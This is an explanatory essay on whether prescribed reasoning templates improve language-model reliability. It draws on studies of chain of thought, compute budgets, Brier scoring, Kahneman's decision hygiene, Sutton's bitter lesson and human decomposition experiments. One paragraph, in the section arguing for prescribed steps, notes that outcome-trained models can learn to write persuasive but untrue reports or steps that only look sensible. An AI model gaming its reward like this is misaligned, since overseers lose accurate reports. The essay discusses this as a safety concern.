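# Does prescribing human-style reasoning steps make language models more reliable?

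## What a prescribed reasoning template is and what reliability means

A reasoning template is a fixed list of steps or fields, written by people, that a language model must complete before or while it answers. Many templates copy procedures that people recommend to one another: start from a base rate (how often events of this kind happen), list the factors that bear on the case, weigh them, then conclude. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, published a typical example, the standard prompt for Metaculus's own forecasting bots. It requires the model to write, in order, the time left before the outcome, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in No, a scenario that ends in Yes, and a probability.

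People usually write such prompts to get more reliable answers. Whether the prompts work depends on what the template replaces and what "reliable" means, and published studies differ on both.

### How text already written affects what follows

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes in the whole text so far, meaning the prompt plus its own output, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the step repeats. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, give the standard formula for the probability of a whole text:

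$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ in a text of $L$ tokens, and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. So a base rate in the first line of an answer is part of the input when the model writes the probability in the last line, but the last line can't change the first.

Researchers call the intermediate text a chain of thought. Its content can help because a model that has written down a subtotal does not have to work it out again. Its length can help too, because the network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A discussion on Redwood Research's blog explains that the step that produces the answer can use the results of computation at earlier tokens.

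Even a short piece of text early in the output can change a model's accuracy. *TORSO* (Kim, Lee and Lim, 2025) forced small models to open their output with a "reasoning" tag and to introduce the final answer with another tag, and changed nothing else. The average score of one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 63% to 73% across six benchmarks. Tags made of random letters lowered its score on school maths problems from 77% to about 72%. Newer models often reason at length without such tags, so they would probably gain less.

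Order matters for the same reason. When Yu and colleagues asked for the answer before the reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, fell by up to 67% relative to the usual order. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for a human-style template called STAR, which lost its benefit when the conclusion had to come first. But LLaDA, a diffusion language model that refines all positions of a text together, lost at most 14% in the reversed order. Given a form whose first field is the probability, most models answer immediately and add an explanation afterwards. Reasoning models are an exception because they are trained to write a long chain of thought before they fill in anything.

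### One question handled four ways

Suppose an analyst asks whether Halden Stores, an invented retail chain, will file for bankruptcy by 30 June 2027.

She can ask for a direct answer, an answer with no written reasoning before it. The model returns "12%" and nothing else.

She can ask for free reasoning, in which the model writes out its thinking but chooses its own steps. It might start with a loan that falls due in March, compare Halden with a rival that collapsed, and settle on 15% without mentioning a base rate. On a second run, it might start with the base rate.

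She can supply a template with five fields: the base rate, the factors that raise the risk, the factors that lower it, the weight of each factor, and the probability. The model fills in all five in a single call (one request and one reply).

Or she can turn the same template into a pipeline that makes a separate call for each field and passes the output of earlier calls to later ones. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this prompt chaining and notes that developers can add automatic checks between calls. For instance, a program could reject a base rate that comes without a source.

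| Method | What people fix | What they leave to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The form of the answer | Everything else, with no written trace |
| Free reasoning | That reasoning comes before the answer | Which considerations to raise, their order, when to stop |
| Template, one call | Which fields to fill and in what order | The content of every field, and how the fields combine |
| Pipeline, five calls | The fields, their order, and what each call gets to see | The content of each field |

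The template leaves some important choices to the model. The first field is for a base rate, but the model decides which group of companies to compare Halden with. Retail chains in general rarely go bankrupt in a given year, while chains that have just missed an interest payment do so far more often, so this choice may change the final number more than everything in the other four fields. The last field also doesn't have to follow from the rest unless the template's author adds a formula, so the model can list three grave risks, call them all heavy, and still write 5%.

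### Three comparisons that studies often run together

A claim that "structured reasoning improves accuracy" can rest on any of three different contrasts.

One comparison is between reasoning and no reasoning. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 papers that make this comparison and also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Writing out a chain of thought helped mainly with maths and logic, and much less elsewhere. A study that compares a template only with direct answers is making the same comparison. If the template does better, the gain may come simply from writing something before answering, and free reasoning might have done as well.

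Another sets prescribed steps against steps the model chooses. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, comes close to a clean test. Fan gave models 100 hard competition maths problems with a bare instruction to think step by step, then with a five-part template (understanding of the problem, known values, approach, checked solution, answer). One version of the template asked for ordinary prose and another for JSON, a format that software can read. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

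| Model | Free reasoning | Template in prose | Template in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The strongest of these models showed no change. The other two lost eight or nine points when the prompt prescribed steps, and then far more when the format was added. Fan attributes the smaller loss to the length of the prompt, but the longer prompt is also the one that prescribes the steps, so this design cannot separate the two effects. The effect of the format also needs to be considered separately, because many templates in practical use are JSON forms. That effect seems to be fading. *The Format Tax* (2026), which covers ten models, finds almost no loss in recent closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the parameters. It may not have disappeared entirely, since Fan saw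 Claude Opus 4.7 drop from 96.2% to 91.0% under JSON on harder problems, a difference of seven answers in 133.

The remaining contrast is between using one call and using several. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model from the Claude 1.3 era break 1,200 questions into sub-questions of its own. The model got 85.6% of the original questions right when it answered the sub-questions within one call, and 81.8% when it answered each in a separate call that did not contain the original question. Both versions use sub-questions, so the difference of about four points comes from separating the calls. Comparing a five-call pipeline with free reasoning in one call would have changed both the use of sub-questions and the number of calls.

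### The extra effort that a template buys

A template usually makes a model do more work. Filling in five fields takes more words than a short free answer, a field for the base rate may prompt a web search the model would otherwise have skipped, and five calls use more compute than one. Any of these can improve an answer, whether or not the steps themselves help.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single call and several multi-call designs the same total number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require chaining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single call averaged 39.0% and a sequential pipeline 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the pipeline scored higher, but the models wrote hardly any useful reasoning. At the larger token limits, the single call was the best design or statistically tied with the best.

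Tran and Kiela also offer a reason to expect this. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context available to a single call, and $M$ the messages that pass between calls. Since the messages are derived from the context, they cannot carry more information about the answer than the context does: $I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$. The guarantee assumes that the single call uses its context perfectly. Models often use long or cluttered contexts badly, and in those cases a pipeline that filters the material may match or outperform a single call.

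The Gemini models tended to stop thinking well short of their budget, so Tran and Kiela added a short scaffold telling them to identify ambiguities, propose interpretations, select one, and then answer. This scaffold is a reasoning template, but they used it to make the models think for longer. It mostly raised the accuracy of Gemini models on one of the two datasets, and it usually did not help the open model Qwen3 at moderate budgets. A reader who saw only the Gemini results, with no record of thinking length, could easily have credited the four steps rather than the longer thinking.

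Even meaningless text can now improve a model's answers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens placed before the answer, but more recent models do gain. Claude Opus 4.5, made to answer competition maths problems immediately, went from 45% to 51% when a count from 1 to 300 separated the problem from the answer. Part of a template's benefit could in principle come from the added text, regardless of its content.

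A fair test of the Halden template would therefore give free reasoning the same number of tokens and searches, and would compare a pipeline of five calls with, say, the average of five free answers. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) argued for comparing strategies at equal budgets after finding that the performance of seven reasoning strategies rose with the computation they used. But computation does not explain every difference in performance. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), simple strategies stopped improving as the budget grew, and more elaborate ones exceeded the level they had reached.

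Equal token limits can also bias the comparison against the template. Much of Haiku's loss in Fan's JSON condition came from the model running out of tokens before finishing the form. But GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with a limit four times as high.

### The components of reliability

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is the component of reliability that most studies report. Scoring errors can distort comparisons between prompts with and without a template. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) scored multiple-choice answers from five small models by their first character, a common shortcut. When the prompt asked for a chain of thought, measured average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, because the outputs now began with words such as "Let" or "First" instead of the answer. Searching the same outputs for the final answer recovered nearly all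 of the loss.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated model gives many companies a 20% chance of bankruptcy, about a fifth of them should go bankrupt. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from discrimination, which is whether the scores separate cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't.

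Consistency is agreement across repeated runs of the same question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score consistency on each task as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on each task. They found that consistency stayed low even as accuracy rose, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

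Two further components concern the text around the answer. The hallucination rate is the share of answers in which the model states as fact something that is false or unsupported by its sources, such as a loan condition that appears in none of Halden's filings. Faithfulness is how accurately the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Researchers test it by, for example, altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

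A method can do better on one of these components and worse on another. In the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, ordinary chain of thought got 86.0% of questions right, while answering sub-questions in separate calls got 81.8% right. But the separate calls were more faithful by one measure. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the written reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6% of the time with separate calls and 9.6% of the time with chain of thought.

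Forecasts are usually evaluated with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Honest probabilities score best on average. If events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, forecasting 0.7 for each gives an average score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.25. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1, so higher is better in their results.

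The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. In an invented example, two of 100 companies go bankrupt. A model that answers directly gives every company a 2% chance of bankruptcy. Its calibration is perfect, but its forecasts don't distinguish the companies in danger from the rest. Its Brier score is 0.0196. With a template, the same model gives 30% to ten companies, including both that fail, and 10% to the other ninety. The ten make a useful watch list, but the probabilities are too high in both groups, since only two of the ten companies at 30% fail and none of the ninety at 10% do. The Brier score is therefore worse, at 0.026. Accuracy is 98% in both cases because neither set of forecasts puts any company above 50%.

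## Three views on prescribing the steps

People who work with language models or study human judgment have reasons, even before seeing test results, to expect a template to help or to get in the way. Some argue that a good procedure makes any judge, human or model, more reliable. Others argue that a capable model will find better steps than people can write for it. A third group, between these two, expects the answer to depend on the task, the quality of the parts and the method of combining them.

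### The case for prescribing the steps

One argument for templates comes from research on how people make decisions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, presented it to business executives in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019). They start with how a board normally judges something like an acquisition. The directors take in information, form an overall impression, and draw their conclusion from that impression.

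Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony think such impressions go wrong in predictable ways. An impression is tidier than the facts, because someone who likes a company tends to ask questions whose answers support that opinion. It forms early, on little evidence, and then changes slowly. It also gives facts the wrong weight, so recent news of political trouble can count for more than a dull statistic. Besides these biases, impressions vary at random, which they call noise. When organisations compared professionals in the same job, the professionals' evaluations often differed by 50% or more.

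Their remedy, the mediating assessments protocol, has three parts. The decision-makers list a handful of important attributes in advance. They rate each one separately, using only the evidence about that attribute. They discuss the decision as a whole only once they can see all the ratings, unless they find something that would end the deal at once, such as accounting fraud. Kahneman told The Washington Post that an essential purpose of the protocol is "to delay intuition". He and Sibony later wrote in *Noise* that it combines most of their strategies for "decision hygiene". That term comes from handwashing, which prevents infections without anyone knowing which ones.

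The ratings are numbers because words are easy to reinterpret. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol had found that "strong", describing a management team, could mean either praise or doubt, depending on what the reader already thought of the company. Numbers also leave a record, so when an investment fails, the firm can look up which assessment was wrong and change the scale or the question. Members of the firm reported that the protocol saved time and led to some better decisions, but Kahneman and his co-authors expected that measuring its effects would take years.

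Much of this seems to apply to the Halden forecast. A model that reasons freely might start with the loan due in March and interpret everything else in light of it. The template makes the model state a base rate, even when the loan offers a more compelling explanation, and give the probability last. Two runs should differ less if both have to consider the same things. The template also lets an analyst compare the stated base rate with published bankruptcy figures.

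Separate assessment is the hardest requirement to carry over. The ordinary one-call template keeps the order of the protocol, but a negative answer in the first field can influence the other four, which independent assessment is supposed to prevent. A pipeline would follow the protocol more closely if the call for each factor received only the documents it needs and the last call received all the results.

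Some AI safety researchers recommend explicit steps for a different reason. They distinguish between supervising outcomes and supervising process. Supervising outcomes means adjusting a system according to how good its final results are. DeepMind's MuZero learned Go, chess and shogi this way. One of its networks looks like a model of the game, but training adjusted all the networks together, so it may not represent the game in a way people would recognise. Supervising process means judging each step by whether it is sensible, without waiting for the final result.

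On a long task, this requires someone to break the work into short tasks that make sense on their own, an approach known as factored cognition. Suppose the question is whether iron supplements would help a particular patient. One worker could search for trials, another judge how well each trial was run, another check whether its participants resembled the patient, and another combine the findings. A person can demonstrate or grade each of these tasks in a reasonable time, even if she could never check the whole review. A model could learn all of them if it had enough examples of each.

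Supporters of process supervision make two main arguments for it. The first is that outcome data is scarce for many of the questions people most want help with. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, but someone who advises on a pension reform may still not know after thirty years whether the advice was good. The second argument is about safety. Training on outcomes rewards a model for doing well on a measure that is only a proxy for what people want. If readers' ratings decide the reward, a model can learn to write reports that are persuasive rather than true, and a more capable model will be better at finding such shortcuts. If people understand what each component is for and judge it only on that job, the system has no overall score to exploit. But the grades for individual steps are also proxies, and a model could learn to write steps that merely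 look sensible.

This argument supports templates only indirectly, because it is mainly about how to build and train systems. A template gives the analyst steps she can check, but it changes only what a finished model writes, not how the model was trained. Factored cognition also doesn't require a fixed list of steps. Splitting up a task is itself a task, so the system can do it and people can check the pieces. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument for supervising process and still let the model choose its steps.

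Supporters also concede that training all of a system's parts together to improve one measure can almost always improve it, and that this approach has already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Critics add that a process with many parts can be as hard to understand as a trained network. People who train models for a living tend to draw a stronger conclusion from the history of structured systems being replaced.

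### The case for letting the model find its steps

They usually cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same sequence in field after field. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which improves for a while and then stalls. Eventually a method that contains less human knowledge and uses far more computation overtakes it.

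Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while most computer chess researchers were working on ways to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features researchers had chosen.

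Sutton's explanation is partly economic. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and researchers who design for the amount they have now produce methods that can't make good use of more. But he also thinks the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run. This last point applies directly to reasoning templates. Experts describe good judgment as "Start from a base rate, list the factors, weigh them, conclude", but this may leave out much of what good forecasters actually do.

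A related argument is that people use lists and fixed procedures because they can keep only a few things in mind at once, get tired, and forget what they read an hour ago. A model has its whole prompt available at every token, so a procedure designed around human weaknesses might make the model work on problems it doesn't have. One reply is that models learn from human writing and may have picked up human errors, such as giving a vivid story too much weight. In that case, a remedy that works for people could work for models too.

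Training on outcomes is a way to find steps that suit the model. The model writes several attempts at each practice question, a program checks the final answers, and training then makes text like that in the successful attempts more probable. Nobody specifies the steps. If checking a result by a second method tends to lead to correct answers, the model will learn to do it more often. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 relied on this kind of training. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Chinese lab Moonshot's report on another early reasoning model, describes training without process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning.

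Sutton's essay became a key reference for this line of work, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reported. In April 2025 he went further in a paper with David Silver, then a leading researcher at Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, they called for AI to shift from training on human knowledge to learning from its own experience. Today's reasoning models only partly follow this approach, since they learn from an enormous amount of human text before reinforcement learning begins.

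Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, applied the bitter lesson to the prompts and software that people build around models. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he recalled that engineers had put a lot of work into systems that called models like GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Once reasoning models arrived, people could just give them the question, and Brown said that using those systems with the new models in many ways made the results worse. He expects much of what people build around reasoning models to be "washed away by scale" as well.

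Brown spent years working on programs that play games such as poker and Diplomacy, and for a long time he thought a program needed an explicit model of the other players. He now thinks that large enough models learn to represent other people's motives without anyone building that in. If he is right, models will soon consider each party's incentives without a template that tells them to.

Brown also responded to the worry that outcome data is scarce. He considers Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes long reports, proof that reasoning models can do well on tasks with no easily verifiable measure of success. His evidence was that the models do very well at this work and that the product is popular. But supporters of process supervision distrust popularity as a measure, because readers may like a report without being able to tell whether it is correct.

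People have continued to build software around models since then. Brown (2026) still ended *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, with a quotation from Sutton's essay. But he also told the students that o1 had worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes, while scaffolds (the programs and prompts that direct a model's work) now run for days or weeks. Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, goes further and bets that the language models of the near future will be what people now call scaffolds. Zhang's example is a recursive language model, in which a neural network works inside a programming environment and can call itself on parts of a problem. This argument challenges the idea that only the network matters, but it gives little support to reasoning templates, because the scaffold is the same for every task and does not contain a human expert's list of steps.

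The bitter lesson may also apply less strongly to prompts than to research programmes. Sutton warned against spending years on methods that more computation would make obsolete, while a template takes perhaps ten minutes to write. He also says that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term. Brown similarly advises developers to use such tools if they help today, but not to spend six months building something that the next model may make useless. So a developer could accept both arguments and still use the Halden template this year, provided that she retests it whenever she changes models.

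OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes the related argument that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The argument is about how models should behave rather than which reasoning steps they should follow.

### The case that it depends

Few people would defend always using a template or always letting the model reason freely. The view that "it depends" is more useful when its proponents state the conditions in advance, because otherwise it is consistent with any result.

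Whether prescribed steps help depends most obviously on the task. Brown himself gave an example where thinking hardly helps. If a model has no web access and didn't learn a person's birth date in training, long reflection produces at best an educated guess. Reasoning is more useful in tic-tac-toe, because everything needed to work out the best move is on the board. These examples are about whether to reason at all, but a similar distinction may apply to prescribed steps. People know a correct procedure for some tasks, such as calculating tax, but nobody can say what the steps would be for others, such as judging whether a joke is funny.

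The quality of the parts matters as well. Suppose the Halden template asks first for the probability that the company fails to refinance the loan due in March, and then for the probability of bankruptcy in each case. With $B$ for bankruptcy and $F$ for a failed refinancing, the rule for combining them is:

$$P(B) = P(F)\,P(B \mid F) + P(\text{not } F)\,P(B \mid \text{not } F)$$

If the three estimates are 30%, 40% and 2%, the result is $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.02 = 13.4\%$. The formula is correct for any estimates, but bad estimates can still produce a bad forecast. A model that wrongly puts the chance of a failed refinancing at 60% gets 24.8%, so guessing 15% overall would have been closer. Doubling the last estimate to 4% raises the result only to 14.8%. The template therefore helps if the model knows more about Halden's loan than about Halden's general prospects, and it can do harm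 if the model knows less about the loan.

Combining the parts with a formula prevents an early impression from returning at the last step, but it also leaves out anything that has no field, such as a rumour that a rival is about to buy the company. In MIT Sloan Management Review, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because weights leave no room for criteria that interact. For example, a late loan payment and a falling share price together may be much worse than the sum of the two. The three also advise against treating every assessment equally, and would put make-or-break questions first, such as whether a new technology works at all.

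Their protocol therefore ends in an overall judgment, which they trust more once the separate ratings are available. The Halden template can use either a formula, which may miss something important, or a final field in which the model can override the others.

### The questions on which the views part

The test that separates the three positions compares language models that follow a template with ones that reason freely, at equal effort. Results from human subjects matter more to some positions than to others. The argument that models should use templates because templates help people depends on those results being solid and carrying over to models. People who think models should find their own steps can accept all of the results and still argue that models differ from people.

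The predictions below follow from the arguments for each position. Sutton and Kahneman were not writing about prompts for language models, and their own predictions might be more cautious.

| Question | Prescribe the steps | Let the model find its steps | It depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people judge better in parts? | Yes, on most complex questions | Possibly, but this says little about models | Yes, if they know the parts better than the whole and combine them well |
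| Does reasoning in words ever make answers worse? | Rarely, and mostly when the steps are badly chosen | Yes, especially when the steps are imposed | Yes, on kinds of task that people can identify in advance |
| Do prescribed steps improve models' forecasts? | Yes, and they make repeated runs more consistent | Not compared with free reasoning of equal length | Only if they bring in something the model would have left out, such as a base rate |
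| Do errors cancel or multiply between steps? | They mostly cancel, if the assessments are separate | They multiply, because a fixed order keeps the model from going back | They cancel if they are independent, and spread if later steps build on earlier ones |
| Do required fields lead to invented content? | Seldom, because a field exposes a gap that prose would hide | Often, because the model must write something in every field | Mainly if the model lacks the information and the form doesn't allow "unknown" |
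| Does a template still help a reasoning model? | Yes, as checklists help experts | No, and it will do more harm as models improve | Seldom for accuracy, but sometimes for coverage and checking |
| Does a completed template show what determined the answer? | Largely, because the steps come before the answer | No more than free reasoning does | Only if a formula computes the answer from the fields |

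## Do people estimate quantities better in parts?

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) argue in *Judgmental Decomposition* that people know more than they first think. Their example is estimating how many copies a year a new magazine about raising exotic animals would sell. Most people would say they have no idea, but they would reject both 100 million and anything under a thousand. Decomposition is one way to use that knowledge. An estimator could start with the number of households, guess what share keep unusual animals and what share of those would subscribe, and multiply.

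Most experiments on estimating in parts use quantities from almanacs and company reports, because researchers can check the answers. They usually compare people who get a list of sub-questions with people who just give a number. For language models, this is more like comparing a template with a direct answer than with free reasoning.

### Early experiments

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five questions each. One was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970 (51 million). Half the students answered directly. The other half estimated the population, the size of the average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each owner used, and the share of packs that were colour. Simple arithmetic then turned these figures into an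 estimate of the total.

The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1. If the true value is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both score 5.

Estimates built from sub-questions were significantly more accurate than direct estimates in nine of 13 comparisons across three groups of students. They were less accurate in only one, with an error ratio of 6.0 against 5.9. On American tobacco production, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, against 20% of the estimates in parts. The gain was largest on the hardest question, about a contest in which Philadelphia high school students wrote out postcards advertising a chewing gum. The median error ratio in one group fell from 831 to 148, which is still a very large error.

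Some of the benefit of sub-questions may have come from extra time. The third group had to use the full 15 minutes whether they estimated directly or answered sub-questions. Their direct estimates for tobacco had a median error ratio of 9.0, compared with 18.0 and 103.2 in the other two groups, and sub-questions only reduced it to 5.7. The wording and order of the questions also changed for that group, so time is only one possible explanation.

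MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic also found in a 1988 study that decomposition helped. MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that the averages in both studies hid a difference between two kinds of problem, so they reanalysed the data. They picked out "extreme" quantities, meaning those more than seven digits long, about which people were also very uncertain. On six such problems from the 1988 study, the median error ratio was 99.3 for holistic estimates and 3.0 for estimates in parts. On five smaller quantities that people largely agreed about, such as the number of physicians, decomposition was slightly worse, with a ratio of 2.3 compared with 1.8 for holistic estimates. In the 1975 study, decomposition reduced the ratio from 18.0 to 5.7 on three extreme problems, and from 5.4 to 2.3 on the one smaller quantity, the number of high school dropouts.

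These figures warrant caution because MacGregor and Armstrong chose the dividing lines after the data were collected. The 1988 figures also compare group averages, in which individual errors partly cancel.

They argue that size matters because people have little feeling for very large numbers. As evidence, they offer their own mistake in the 1975 article, which gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other papers cited the figure for years without anyone questioning it.

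### The 1994 experiment

For a new test, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and randomly assigned them to holistic or decomposed versions of ten problems, which produced 1,078 estimates. The table gives the average error ratio for each problem (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme answers). All quantities except wheat are for the United States.

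| Quantity | Correct answer | Holistic | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents to date | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
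| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| World wheat production, bushels per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition did better on five of the six large quantities, and the median reduction in the error ratio was 19.78. MacGregor and Armstrong call this "approximately a 20-fold improvement", but 19.78 is a difference between ratios. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold, which is still large. Only three of the five gains were individually statistically significant. The largest gain, for car accidents, also looks overstated. According to the paper's quartiles, a quarter of the decomposed estimates were 1.2 million or below, about twenty times too low, and that alone would push the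 average error ratio above 2.

Results for the four small quantities were mixed. With sub-questions, estimates improved significantly for the coin, got worse for the presidents and bank failures by amounts that could be chance, and got much worse for Argentine immigration. A quarter of the immigration estimates were above roughly 20,000 people a year without sub-questions and above roughly 550,000 with them.

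Differences in familiarity do not seem to explain why decomposition helps with some quantities and harms others. Splitting the question greatly improved estimates for one of two quantities, Argentine immigration and wheat production, and greatly worsened them for the other. Yet people who made holistic estimates rated their knowledge of the two about equally low, at 2.15 and 2.24 respectively on a scale from 1 to 10.

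The difference seems to come from the components. People agreed more about the components of the wheat question than about the total, but they disagreed about each component of the immigration question as much as about the answer, and their errors were not independent. The immigration sub-questions also asked for the population of the United States, so a question about a few thousand people began with a number in the hundreds of millions. The median estimate of that population was wrong by a factor of nearly two. Supplying the true figure, as researchers in another study did, would have helped, but an error of that size explains only a small part of an error ratio of 47.

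Decomposition also made people less confident, which partly corrected their overconfidence. Those who answered holistically thought, on average, that their estimate had a 38.9% chance of being within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% of the estimates were. With sub-questions, the figures were 32.6% and 9.0%. The gap therefore narrowed from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points, although slightly fewer estimates were close to the truth.

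### Three conditions and the arithmetic behind them

MacGregor and Armstrong state three conditions for decomposition to work. The whole should be hard to estimate. The parts should be easier to estimate, meaning their errors are relatively smaller. The errors in the parts should not have strong positive correlations, because errors in the same direction compound instead of offsetting each other.

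Logarithms show how the last two conditions interact. If the target is a product of $n$ parts, $T = X_1 X_2 \cdots X_n$, then its logarithm is the sum of theirs. Let $e_i$ be the log of the estimate of part $i$ minus the log of its true value. The log error of the total is then $e = e_1 + e_2 + \cdots + e_n$, and its variance is:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) = \sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(e_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

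The covariances measure how far the errors move together. If the errors are independent, the second sum is zero.

Suppose that holistic estimates of some quantity have a log error with a standard deviation of 1.5. In base 10, that means a typical answer is wrong by a factor of about 32. Someone splits the quantity into three parts, each with a log error of 0.6, or a factor of about 4. If the errors are independent, the total has a log error of

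$$\sqrt{3 \times 0.6^2} = \sqrt{1.08} \approx 1.04$$

which is a factor of about 11 and a clear improvement. Now suppose that each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8. Each covariance is $0.8 \times 0.36 = 0.288$, and there are three pairs, so the log error becomes

$$\sqrt{1.08 + 2 \times 3 \times 0.288} = \sqrt{2.808} \approx 1.68$$

This is a factor of about 47, worse than the holistic estimate, even though every part is much easier to estimate than the whole. With these numbers, decomposition stops helping once the correlation passes about 0.54.

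Such a correlation could arise in the 1975 tobacco question. A student with many friends who smoke might overestimate both the share of Americans who smoke cigarettes and the number each smoker smokes per day.

The formula describes how errors scatter around their average. If the average itself is too high because people tend to overestimate every part, that bias accumulates as well. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, two parts that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high, since $1.2 \times 1.2 = 1.44$. With three such parts, the product is 73% too high.

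Adding estimates doesn't compound their errors in this way. If a company forecasts sales separately for its northern and southern regions and both forecasts are 20% too high, the total is also 20% too high, however many regions there are. MacGregor's later handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that multiplicative decomposition is especially sensitive to correlated errors, and recommends splitting the same problem in several ways where possible and reconciling the results. Correlated errors can also compound when probabilities are multiplied.

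Nobody knows the correlations in advance, so the 1994 paper suggests a pretest. The analyst first asks people how much they know about the quantity. If they know little, about 20 people estimate it, and if the top quarter of their answers have seven digits or more, decomposition is worth considering. The analyst then compares how much people disagree about the whole, each part and the recombined answer, and keeps the estimate of the whole if people disagree less about it. This detects parts that are harder to estimate than the whole, but it can miss a shared bias, because people who are all wrong in the same direction may agree closely.

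### Trends, seasons and special events

Businesses more often need to forecast a series, such as monthly sales, than to estimate an almanac fact. The parts of a sales record might include a long-term trend, a seasonal pattern, the effects of particular events and random noise, and a person looking at the graph has to judge all of them at once.

Edmundson (1990), in *Decomposition; a strategy for judgemental forecasting*, tested a graphical program that took people through the components of a time series one at a time. They first drew the trend, which the program stored and removed from the graph. They did the same for the seasonal pattern, then judged what was left, and the program recombined the pieces. The forecasts were significantly more accurate than unaided judgment and also beat a standard statistical method, exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data.

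This procedure seems well suited to the three conditions. Each component is easier to see when the others are set aside, and people never have to combine the components in their heads. Many reasoning templates lack that last feature.

Events such as promotions and strikes make forecasting harder. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005), in *Forecasting support systems for the incorporation of event information*, found that people forecast better when a program had them estimate the effect of each event separately. Webby and colleagues had expected the program to help most when people had the most information to handle, but it helped no more then. So decomposition may not work mainly by reducing overload, or making the extra estimates may add to the load.

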